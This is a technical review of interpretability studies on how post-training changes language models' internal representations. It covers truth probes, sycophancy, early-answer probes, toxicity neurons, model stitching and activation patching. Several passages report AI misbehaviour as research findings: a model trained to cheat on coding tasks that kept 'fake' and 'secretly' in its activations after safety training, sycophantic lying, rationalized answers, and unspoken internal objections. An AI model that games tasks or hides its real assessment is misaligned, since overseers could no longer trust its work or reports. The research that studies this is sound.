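The study also looked for the source of post-trained models' greater confidence. Some neurons in the last layer adjust a model's confidence without changing which token it ranks first. Largely the same neurons did this before and after post-training, with similar strength, so they can't explain the increase.

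These results suggest that post-training creates new mechanisms for refusing while leaving simple factual judgments largely intact. They don't isolate the effect of preference training, since the chat models had been through every training stage and the SFT model was trained with a different developer's recipe. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) offers some evidence about the separate stages, finding that SFT moved representations linked to behaviour further from the base model than reinforcement learning did, and suggesting that DPO may often preserve more of them.

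### Falsehoods that please the user

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether truth probes also work when a model drops its own answer to agree with a user. A statement about Kozhikode can't test this because it puts no pressure on the model to please anyone.

The researchers asked each model science and mathematics questions, then repeated the questions with a short biography of an expert and the answer that expert gave. Sometimes the expert's answer differed from the model's original one and the model switched to it, which the researchers call sycophantic lying. They paired each of these cases with one in which the expert gave the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart just by detecting agreement.

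In the chat version of Llama 70B, probes fitted on one kind of plain statement, such as definitions or facts about fiction, worked well on other kinds but did little better than chance on sycophantic answers. The gap was smaller in the base models. Probes fitted on plain statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, compared with 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version.

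A probe fitted on the sycophantic cases themselves could still separate sycophantic answers from honest ones in the chat model, with an AUROC above 0.95. A single probe fitted on all the datasets together also did well on each of them. Post-training seems to have moved this distinction away from the direction that separates ordinary truths from falsehoods.

This is compatible with the results of Du and colleagues. The direction for plain facts can stay the same while its relation to sycophantic answers changes. A probe trained on the base model could keep working on "The city of Paris is in France" and still miss the chat model's sycophantic wrong answer to an expert. The two papers conflict only over Du and colleagues' broader conclusion that post-training generally preserves the representation of truthfulness. The simple statements they tested can't establish that conclusion.

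The meaning of the separation is less certain. The chat model may still represent its new answer as false, but in a different way when it is agreeing with someone. Or the expert may have changed how the model judges the question, so that it no longer represents the new answer as false. The term "lying" implies the first explanation, but answers are given that label only because they changed.

In two Qwen models, the separation appeared only when the researchers fitted the probes with a stronger penalty on large weights, so the size of the effect also depends on the method. If each model supplied its own changed answers, the base and chat models may have been tested on different questions. The chat models had also been through all of post-training, so the fall from 0.74 can't be attributed specifically to preference training.

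Ying and colleagues make a useful point about how to compare directions. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes can be near zero even when one works almost perfectly on the other's data, because it counts thousands of dimensions in which the activations barely vary. They weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

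This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A close link is expected because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Still, the result means that the low cosine similarity Du and colleagues found between refusal directions would have been weak evidence without their tests of the models' behaviour.

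### Before the first word of reasoning

If preference training makes a model favour a conclusion and then argue for it, researchers might be able to predict the conclusion from its activations before the argument begins. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) tested this with small chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer already written as the model's own, or a tag in the metadata.

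A response counted as motivated if the model switched to the hinted answer, aligned if it would have given that answer anyway, and resistant if it kept a different answer. The researchers left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint. A probe on the activations just before the reasoning began separated motivated responses from the rest with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.82. It distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5 nano, a language model that read the entire reasoning. A probe at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

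The activations contain information about whether the model will follow the hint before it writes anything. This is consistent with the model having already chosen its answer, but doesn't prove it. Models follow hints more often when they are unsure, and the probe may detect that uncertainty, along with whether the hint matches the answer the model was leaning towards. Researchers could check this by comparing the probe with a prediction based only on the model's answer probabilities for the question without a hint.

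The hint also became harder to decode in the middle of the reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, a probe's accuracy at identifying the option an expert had suggested was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance rate of 25% in the middle, and 95% at the end. The model may return to the hint as it chooses an answer. But it can attend to the prompt at any token, so the hint could have influenced the middle of the reasoning too.

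The experiment doesn't compare training stages. It would be worth repeating on the Olmo 3 checkpoints, where the DPO model more often altered a calculation until it produced the planted answer. If early probes predicted such cases better after DPO than after SFT, preference training would seem to have moved the choice earlier.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, used early probes on harder problems without hints. They compared seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, including base, chat and reasoning models, on logic puzzles and MATH problems. They measured how often a probe could find the correct answer from the activations before the model wrote anything, and how often the model's written answer was correct.

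Post-training improved written answers far more than the accuracy of probes on early activations. On true-or-false logic puzzles of three difficulty levels, the best post-trained model beat the base model by 25 to 30 percentage points in written answers but by only 2 to 5 points in probe accuracy. On multiple-choice MATH problems, it gained 54 points in written answers and 12 in probe accuracy. Some of the gain in written answers may come from following the required format, but the results suggest that post-training mainly improves what happens while the model writes, as Dalton found for addition. They don't show which stage of post-training was responsible.

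### Words a model is ready to say

A probe finds only the property its designers chose. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a method that needs no labels. Their "Jacobian lens" lists the words that an activation tends to make a model say, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

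$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The matrix *J*_ℓ is the average effect, over 1,000 prompts, of a small change in the activations at layer ℓ and token *t* on the final activations at that token and later ones, *t′*. Multiplying an activation by *J*_ℓ and passing the result through the model's normal output step gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary.

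The researchers compared one of Anthropic's production models with its base model. In one prompt, a user said they had taken some Tylenol and the pain was gone. When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the post-trained model's top words in the middle of that sentence included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". When it was a standard 1,000 mg, they included "safe". The base model's top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Yet in examples like this, both models gave similar replies.

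Post-training changed how the model internally processed the user's message, even where the answers were much the same. A concern that appeared in the base model only when it replied was already present in the post-trained model while it was processing the message. In nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement, words of sympathy also appeared at this earlier stage.

The lens also found objections that the model did not express. When the researchers began the model's reply with a choice that went against its preferences, the word "BUT" became much more prominent in its activations than in the base model's. The model still argued for the imposed choice in 88% of cases. This resembles a late decision about what to say, in which the model makes an internal assessment but leaves it out of the reply.

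One experiment separates the effects of RLHF from those of earlier training. It used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, first from documents describing such cheating and then through reinforcement learning. As the model began to answer 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were among the top words read from its activations. These words were almost absent in a model without this training. RLHF for safety made them less common but did not remove them, and the model still misbehaved on longer coding tasks. Preference training therefore changed the activations at the start of an analytic task, though in a model trained to misbehave.

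Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether training on text in one context changes processing in another. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. Its behaviour then improved on tasks without interruptions, and representations of words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in its activations. Removing these representations undid most of the improvement. The model was trained to imitate example text, not on preferences, but the result shows that training on what a model says can also affect its processing when it says nothing similar.

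The lens lists only concepts that a single token can express, and a concept missing from the list may still be present in another form. The base model could have represented the overdose as dangerous without being ready to output a word for it. Most of the comparisons also cover every stage of post-training at once. They concern safety, sympathy and the assistant's character, which training targets directly, more than mathematics or weighing evidence.

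### What a high probe score can hide

A model may not use the information that a probe recovers. In one test, Ying and colleagues shifted Llama 8B's activations along the most general truth direction, which separated true from false across all their datasets. This slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, whereas shifting along directions specific to one kind of truth mostly strengthened it, even though those directions were worse at detecting truth.

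Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether a small base model loses information between its final activations and its output scores. On 193 questions the model got wrong, a probe on the activations found the right answer 14% of the time, and a probe on the scores found it 18% of the time. Because the activation probe did no better, they found no evidence of such a loss on these questions.

A strong probe may also learn the task itself. To detect this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), by Hewitt and Liang, introduced control tasks. For example, if a probe is meant to identify parts of speech, researchers give every word a random label and train a second probe to predict it. The activations should contain nothing about these labels, so any success comes from the probe's own ability to memorise. They define

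$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control task is much less informative than one with 93% and 50%. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes could predict parts of speech as accurately as small neural networks while being more selective, meaning that the gap between their real-task and control-task accuracy was larger.

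*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks on the grounds that giving each word a random label creates an unnatural task that a pure memoriser solves best. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe ranked worst of those compared on selectivity but best on the paper's other tests.

As a different control, Zhang and colleagues applied their probes to a model with random weights. They report that these probes did little better than guessing, which is true for most tasks. But on the multiple-choice version of one logic task, the probes scored 55% and 57% at the two easier levels, where guessing gives 25%. The probing method, which also trains a small part of the model's input layer, had evidently learned some of that task by itself.

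Testing a probe on new questions rules out simple memorisation, but the probe can still combine facts that the model kept separate. For example, a model might read that the snack box seller charges $30 and pays $34, and represent both numbers without comparing them. A linear probe can subtract one from the other, because subtraction is a weighted sum, so it could detect that the seller loses money even though the model never worked that out.

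Probes can also detect cues that merely correlate with the property. A probe for true statements about cities might detect that a city and a country often appear together in text. Ying and colleagues cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which truth probes fitted on positive statements failed on statements containing "not". Ying and colleagues also told models to pretend to be dishonest, so the expected response was a false statement, and labelled that response honest. On these labels, a probe for literal truth should have had an AUROC near 0, and a probe for honesty should have had one near 1. The probes scored near 0.55, so they measured neither property cleanly.

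### Probing the steps of a problem

Recognising that Paris is in France mainly requires recalling a fact, whereas working out whether a plan makes money requires combining several facts. Preference training could disrupt how a model combines facts while leaving the truth direction intact.

Studies of individual stages have not yet tested this. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed OLMo 2 7B through post-training on a simpler task, remembering which job belonged to which name. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint changed differently from the accuracy of a frozen probe and of the model's own answers, so conclusions about a stage depend on which measure researchers use. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) probed small models during reinforcement learning on noughts and crosses. Training changed which of the game's concepts dominated the middle layers, but neither added nor removed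 information about them. That training did not use preferences, and the probes covered only the end of the prompt.

The missing experiment would fit probes for the intermediate steps of analytic tasks at every checkpoint, from the base model through SFT, DPO and RLVR. A linear probe must not be able to solve the task by adding up the inputs. For example, the seller could charge $30 a box and choose between two suppliers. Supplier A charges $28 a box for large orders and $34 for small ones, and supplier B does the reverse. Neither the supplier nor the order size alone determines whether she makes a profit, so a linear probe will be right half the time if the activations only represent those two facts separately. It can do better only if the model has combined them.

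Half of the prompts would be neutral and half hopeful, with profitable and unprofitable plans equally common in both. If a refitted probe were as accurate after DPO as before, even on hopeful prompts that the model now answered wrongly, the model would still be combining the facts. The fault would then more likely lie in a later step, which *Represented but misread* (2026) studies by comparing probe results with the model's answers. If the probe became less accurate after DPO, but only on hopeful prompts, preference training would probably have changed how the model combines the facts.

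The experiment should also probe for the steps during the written reasoning. If early tokens usually come before the subtraction and late ones after it, a probe can succeed just by detecting a token's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by training a second probe on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. In its main results, all 50 real probes beat their shuffled counterparts, so they had detected more than position.

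## Changing and comparing the internals

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. To learn whether a difference between two checkpoints affects their answers, researchers have to intervene. They can copy activations, or whole layers, from one checkpoint into the other and see whether the second then behaves more like the first.

### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, less prone to insults and swearing. They trained it on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and its average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

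Each layer of such a model has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block of several thousand neurons. Neuron *i* has a fixed vector *v*ᵢ, which it adds to the activations in proportion to how strongly it fires, *m*ᵢ. The block's total contribution is

$$\sum_i m_i v_i$$

Lee and colleagues compared neurons' vectors with a probe for toxic text and found some that make toxic words more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the activations lowered the toxicity score to 0.305, so the vectors affect what the model writes.

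DPO barely changed these vectors. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. But the toxic neurons fired less, because tiny changes across many layers had shifted the activations away from the patterns that triggered them. The researchers could make the model toxic again by reactivating the neurons. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to write toxic text without removing it.

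Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that toxic neurons account for only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In four models that had not yet undergone DPO, they set each of the 256 most toxic neurons to its average activation after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

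The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. In each model, slightly more than half of them pushed less towards toxic text after DPO and the others pushed more, which left a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues set the neurons in the first group to their post-DPO values, they reproduced 85% of the effect in Llama and more than 100% in GPT-2 and Mistral. These figures are high partly because the test left out every neuron that had shifted the other way.

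Both studies show that a model can stop producing an output while keeping the ability to produce it. They also show that small weight changes can add up to a different computation. Neither study tested reasoning, but such widespread changes might affect other tasks too. In Llama, DPO roughly doubled perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which means the model became worse at predicting their text. The training pairs also began with Wikipedia sentences, so the cause may be the training text rather than the restriction.

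### A judgment that got worse

In *Represented but misread*, a November 2026 preprint, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. A search of the SFT data for two of the models found no examples of this analytic task, so any change was probably a side effect.

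Accuracy is a poor measure here, because it mixes a model's ability to tell the texts apart with its readiness to answer "AI". Signal detection theory separates the two. If a hit means calling an AI text "AI" and a false alarm means calling a human text "AI", sensitivity is

$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a model answers "AI" for 84% of the AI texts and 50% of the human ones. Then *z*(0.84) is about 1, *z*(0.50) is 0, and *d′* is about 1. A more cautious model that answers "AI" for 50% and 16% also has a *d′* of about 1. It tells the texts apart equally well but needs more evidence before it says "AI".

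A *d′* of 0 means the model can't distinguish human texts from AI texts. A negative value means it rates human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, which a badly placed threshold can't explain.

Many of the models gave the same answer to almost every text. Laubrock therefore used the difference between the log-probabilities of "AI" and "human" as a graded score, calculated its AUROC, and converted that to sensitivity:

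$$d'=\sqrt{2}\;z(\mathrm{AUROC})$$

The two formulas agree if the scores for both kinds of text follow normal curves of equal width. A *d′* of 1 then corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76.

Probes separated the texts well, with a median *d′* of 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well, so the cues were ordinary features of style. But the *d′* of the models' own answers was often near or below zero. With the same plain prompt, the final model was less sensitive than its base in 14 of 18 combinations of model and text type. The average change in *d′* was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11), enough to take a model from an AUROC of about 0.60 to guessing.

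Results varied widely around the average. Two of the six model families hardly changed, and only 8 of the 18 combinations got worse with all three prompt wordings Laubrock tried. Giving the models 16 labelled examples usually improved their answers, but the post-trained model still did worse than its base model in all five comparisons. So a mistaken idea of AI writing that examples could correct doesn't fully explain the decline.

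Post-training also changed how the models used statistical evidence. Laubrock told them in one prompt that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and in another that 80% did. An ideal observer would shift the log-odds of its answer by ln 16, about 2.77, between the two prompts. The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, giving the stated share too little weight, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, giving it too much. Part of the increase arose because post-trained models give more extreme scores in general.

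### A judgment that got better

Laubrock's second task used 748 publicly available pairs of true and false statements with a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The table shows *d′* for the models' answers, starting with the base model that did worst. The highest possible *d′* on this test is 4.54.

| Model | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
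| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

Probes could recover the truth of nearly every statement before and after training, with a *d′* of at least 4.31 in every model. But the Apertus base model tended to rate false statements as truer than true ones. A truth direction fitted on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" made the same mistake on negated statements, which suggests that the base model's answers depended on whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". Post-training corrected the answers in four models. Two others already answered perfectly before it, and one of them got slightly worse. The Gemma results are less certain because the base versions rarely answered with "True" or "False".

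In Apertus and OLMo 2, both changes came before preference training. On textbook summaries, OLMo 2's *d′* for authorship fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during SFT, then was −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after RLVR. Apertus's fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during SFT and stayed within 0.04 of zero through three later stages, including DPO. The repair of the negated statements was also complete after SFT.

OLMo 3 mostly followed the same pattern. The clearest exception was its Instruct version on the chat messages, where *d′* fell from −0.09 after SFT to −0.30 after DPO.

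### Locating the change

Laubrock used model stitching to find out which layers were responsible. This method joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, and it works without further adjustment because both checkpoints started from the same weights. If post-training had changed only a last step before the output, the upper layers should determine how well the stitched model judges.

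The weights behind the decline in *d′* after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) were in the lower part of the network. On textbook summaries, joining the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers from the base model to the upper 24 from the SFT model gave a *d′* of 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the whole base model. The reverse combination gave −0.50, although three quarters of its layers came from the base model. In OLMo 2, the first 6 SFT layers were enough to produce the full decline.

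Both Apertus combinations gave results outside the range of the two original models, so stitching itself can create effects. When Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints and tested them on a factual task that training had hardly affected, the results stayed close to those of the originals. But the models did that task well, while their judgments of the textbook summaries were near chance, so a small disturbance can more easily change how they rank the texts.

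Activation patching, the replacement experiment that Du and colleagues used, can show which part of the prompt matters. Laubrock gave both checkpoints the same prompt and copied activations at chosen tokens from one into the other. At layer 16, replacing the activations at the text's tokens had no effect on the authorship judgment. Replacing those at the tokens after the text, which contained the question and the cue for an answer, transferred the whole difference between the Apertus checkpoints in both directions. In OLMo 2, it transferred nearly all of the difference or more.

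The change involves early layers but late tokens. This is possible because every token passes through every layer, so the model can start moving information from the text to the question's tokens in the lowest layers. SFT seems to have changed which information the model moved or how it used it. This is closest to a change in the readout, though it starts well before the final step. In Apertus, activations at the text's own tokens also carried part of the difference up to layer 12.

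For negated statements, the location of the repair differed between models. In OLMo 2, copying only the SFT model's activations at the statement into the base model produced 82% of the repair at layer 12. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so SFT had changed how this model represented a negated statement even before the question appeared. In Apertus, the same replacement produced at most 23% of the repair, and most of it appeared at the tokens after the statement. So training can improve the same judgment by changing the internal computation in one model and mainly the readout in another.

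### Two thousand examples

Laubrock then tested whether training data could cause such a change. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with 1,994 added questions about who wrote a news article. The table gives the resulting *d′* on the original texts.

| Texts | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
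| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Correct labels greatly improved the model's judgments of newspaper segments and textbook summaries but made its judgments of chat messages worse than chance. The features that mark a news article as AI-written seem to mark a chat message as human-written. Even a classifier trained on word counts from the news articles ranked the chats in the wrong order. The model could still have told human and AI chats apart, since a probe fitted on its activations worked about as well as before.

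The answers to individual chats also correlated at 0.68 with a probe that Laubrock fitted on news articles in the untouched base model. With random labels, the correlation was 0.04. The training apparently taught the model to answer from information it already represented, and the model then used that information where it was misleading.

This is strong evidence that a small amount of training can redirect a judgment while leaving the representation of the text nearly intact. But the training used SFT, with examples that taught the judgment directly. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline seen after OLMo 2's official SFT, so the cause of that decline remains unknown. Laubrock also chose the set of comparisons for his main significance tests after seeing the results. The work is a single-author preprint, and he can't share the German texts because of copyright,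 confidentiality and consent. Other researchers therefore can't check the authorship results on the same texts, but they can rerun the main analyses of the negated statements.

### Where a user's opinion enters

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examines how a user's opinion affects processing inside a model. Chen and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions that the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly until a user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They also made versions without the opinion, in which they swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. The model is expected to switch to B in both cases, but B is wrong only when the switch follows the user's opinion.

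The researchers copied the last token's activations from the original question into each changed version, one layer at a time. In the version with exchanged letters, this restored the original answer only from layer 17 onwards, so that is where the model retrieves an answer. In the version with an opinion in the prompt, copying began to help at around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the last token before the model retrieved its answer, and it redirected the retrieval.

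A few attention heads in the earlier layers carried the user's opinion. Replacing the output of four of them cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. The same heads mattered when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so they weren't simply copying a letter.

The team then compared these heads with those of the base model. They replaced one head's output and measured what fraction of the shift between two answers disappeared. For the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads, the average was about 0.12 in both models. For the ten strongest opinion heads in the chat model, the average was 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the chat model.

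Post-training hardly changed how the model looked up an answer, but it more than doubled the influence of the attention heads that carried the user's view. A benchmark whose prompts don't include a user's view would not detect this change. The comparison covers all of post-training, not just preference training, and only one pair of models. It also leaves out mathematics and logic, so it doesn't show what happens when a model has to derive the answer.

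Objections that name no alternative, such as "Are you sure?", worked largely through other heads, several of which appeared to suppress the original answer. Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly resist such objections and chat models don't. The comparison with the base model covered only stated opinions, so it doesn't show whether the suppressing heads already exist there.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compares stages more closely, using six kinds of misleading cue in mostly multiple-choice questions. It reports that the attention heads behind cue-following exist after pretraining, and that a small amount of general assistant training activates them in the chat format. In two public training pipelines, the final reinforcement learning stage then made the cues more influential. When the researchers swapped the attention in six middle layers between the DPO and final checkpoints,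 each model's response to suggested answers moved most of the way to the other's. Because the swap isolates the stage after DPO, the extra influence came from reinforcement learning rather than from SFT or DPO. The test used few questions and only one pair of models from each pipeline.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

If post-training mostly adjusts mechanisms that a base model already has, controlling when the model uses them should turn it into something like its trained version. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this on reasoning models.

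The researchers first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's written reasoning into types of behaviour using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break activations down into a limited number of recurring features. For each type, they found a vector that could induce the behaviour when added to the base model's activations. A classifier then controlled when each of these reasoning mechanisms was applied as the base model wrote its answer. The arXiv version of the paper calls this approach "constructive model diffing", because it tries to rebuild the difference between two models from parts.

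The test is how much of the reasoning model's advantage the hybrid recovers:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{hybrid score}-\text{base score}}{\text{reasoning model's score}-\text{base score}}$$

For example, if the base model solved 40% of a set of problems and the reasoning model 80%, a hybrid that solved 70% would have a recovery of 75%. Across nine pairs of models, recovery was about 76% for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning but only 11% for those trained by SFT to imitate a stronger model. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas imitation adds new ones.

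The high figure is more informative than the low one because a successful hybrid shows that the base model's own mechanisms, used at the right times, are enough for most of the gain. A failed hybrid may mean that SFT taught new mechanisms, or only that simple vectors can't capture what it taught. The success also depends on the classifier, which has to identify which mechanism is needed at each point in a problem and may therefore do some of the reasoning itself.

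None of the models in the pairs differs from its base only by preference training. Preference training might resemble reinforcement learning in this respect, especially when a judge compares answers the model wrote itself. But DPO on answer pairs from other models, such as those used for Olmo 3, could be more like imitation.

### Taking a preference update apart

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, examined the changes that preference training makes to the weights. For any weight matrix, the update is the new matrix minus the old one. They split it with singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts ordered by size:

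$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}=\underbrace{\sum_{i\le r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}}_{\text{head}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}}_{\text{tail}}$$

Each part reads one pattern in the activations, *v*ᵢ, and writes another, *u*ᵢ, with strength σᵢ. The head contains the strongest parts (16 in the main experiments), and the tail contains the rest. This head is unrelated to attention heads. In all 12 combinations of model, algorithm and data examined, a few parts became distinctly stronger than the rest during training, while a tail of weaker ones remained.

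The most relevant experiment used DPO on problems whose answers a program could check. One run favoured tasks that need only a short calculation or a fact from the text, while the other favoured tasks that require breaking a problem down and working through several steps. The researchers then added either the head or the tail of each update to the original model.

The head of the DPO update alone produced most of the visible change in behaviour, while the tail alone produced little. Combining the head from one run with the tail from the other gave a model that behaved more like the run that supplied the head. So the head of a DPO update can carry a general tendency in how a model solves problems, and researchers can transfer that tendency to another update.

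The head has more influence than the tail, which is less surprising because the head contains the largest changes by definition. A better test of whether the head's directions matter would scale the tail up to the same size. The tail did contribute to learning, since training restricted to the head failed to recover the full result, especially on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

This is some of the most direct evidence that preference training can change how a model approaches analytic tasks. But both runs trained on such tasks, and the researchers deliberately made the tasks different, so the experiment doesn't show whether preferences about tone or safety would produce a similar tendency. The updates also came mainly from LoRA, which restricts how the weights can change.

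### Neurons that serve both safety and reasoning

Training for safety could affect reasoning if both depend on the same neurons. Such an overlap would also help explain the safety tax. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found signs of one, although they studied the opposite effect, how training for reasoning affects safety.

Researchers fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics and tested how often they complied with harmful requests. Training on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, raised the compliance rate by about 5 percentage points on average. To check whether the mathematical text alone caused the increase, the researchers also trained the models to copy earlier information from the same problems. This had almost no effect on compliance.

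The style of reasoning in the examples also affected harmful compliance. When the researchers edited the solutions to include shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess, harmful compliance rose in all eight models. Removing these shortcuts lowered it in five of them, although the solutions were of similar length.

The researchers used interventions to find neurons that were critical for safety, and these changed more during mathematics training than a control group of neurons did. The researchers also measured entanglement, which is high when the same group of neurons shows both a loss of safety and a gain in mathematics. Entanglement was higher after training on the shortcut solutions, and it correlated with how much safe behaviour the models lost.

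The overlap makes it plausible that safety training affects mathematical reasoning, but doesn't establish it. A neuron that changes during mathematics training may contribute little to mathematics before that training, so altering it for safety might do no harm. Yan and colleagues used SFT on examples that targeted reasoning. The reverse experiment would train a model on preferences about safety alone, find the neurons that changed most, and restore their earlier activations while the model solves mathematics problems. If its accuracy then recovered, the safety training had harmed reasoning through those neurons.

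### What an intervention can establish

If moving some activations from a trained model into its base model reproduces a new behaviour, those activations are sufficient for it in that setting, but they may not be necessary. Moving the base model's activations into the trained model tests whether they are, and can give a very different result. In Laubrock's tests of Gemma 3 4B, activations at the negated statement transferred at most 19% of the repair to the base model. But replacing the trained model's activations there with the base model's removed almost all of the repair, lowering *d′* from 3.42 to 0.09 at layer 11. The repair depended on the trained model's new representation of the statement, even though the base model could make little use of it.

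An intervention that changes nothing is harder to interpret. If two components carry the same information, removing only one may have no effect, as Dalton found with the steps that used a carried digit. Removing a component also removes everything else it does. In the sycophancy study, switching off one opinion head lowered accuracy by up to 6 points on questions without an opinion. Replacing a component's output with its output on a similar prompt is more precise, because it changes only what differs between the two prompts.

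Even a precise replacement shows where a difference is at a given layer, which may not be where it began. By layer 16, the activations of the tokens after a statement contain information from it that was added in all the layers below. If replacing those activations changes the answer, training could have altered the statement's representation, how the model uses it at later tokens, or both. Laubrock notes that replacing the statement's activations at every layer up to that point would separate these possibilities, but he didn't do this.

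Exchanging parts between checkpoints can show that the weights from one training stage cause a difference, but not whether that stage's data or its objective is responsible. The choice of checkpoints also limits what the results can show about preference training. Laubrock's exchanges between individual stages were between base and SFT models, and those in *Many Biases, One Circuit* were between DPO models and the ones that came after them. Neither study exchanged parts between the checkpoints immediately before and after DPO.
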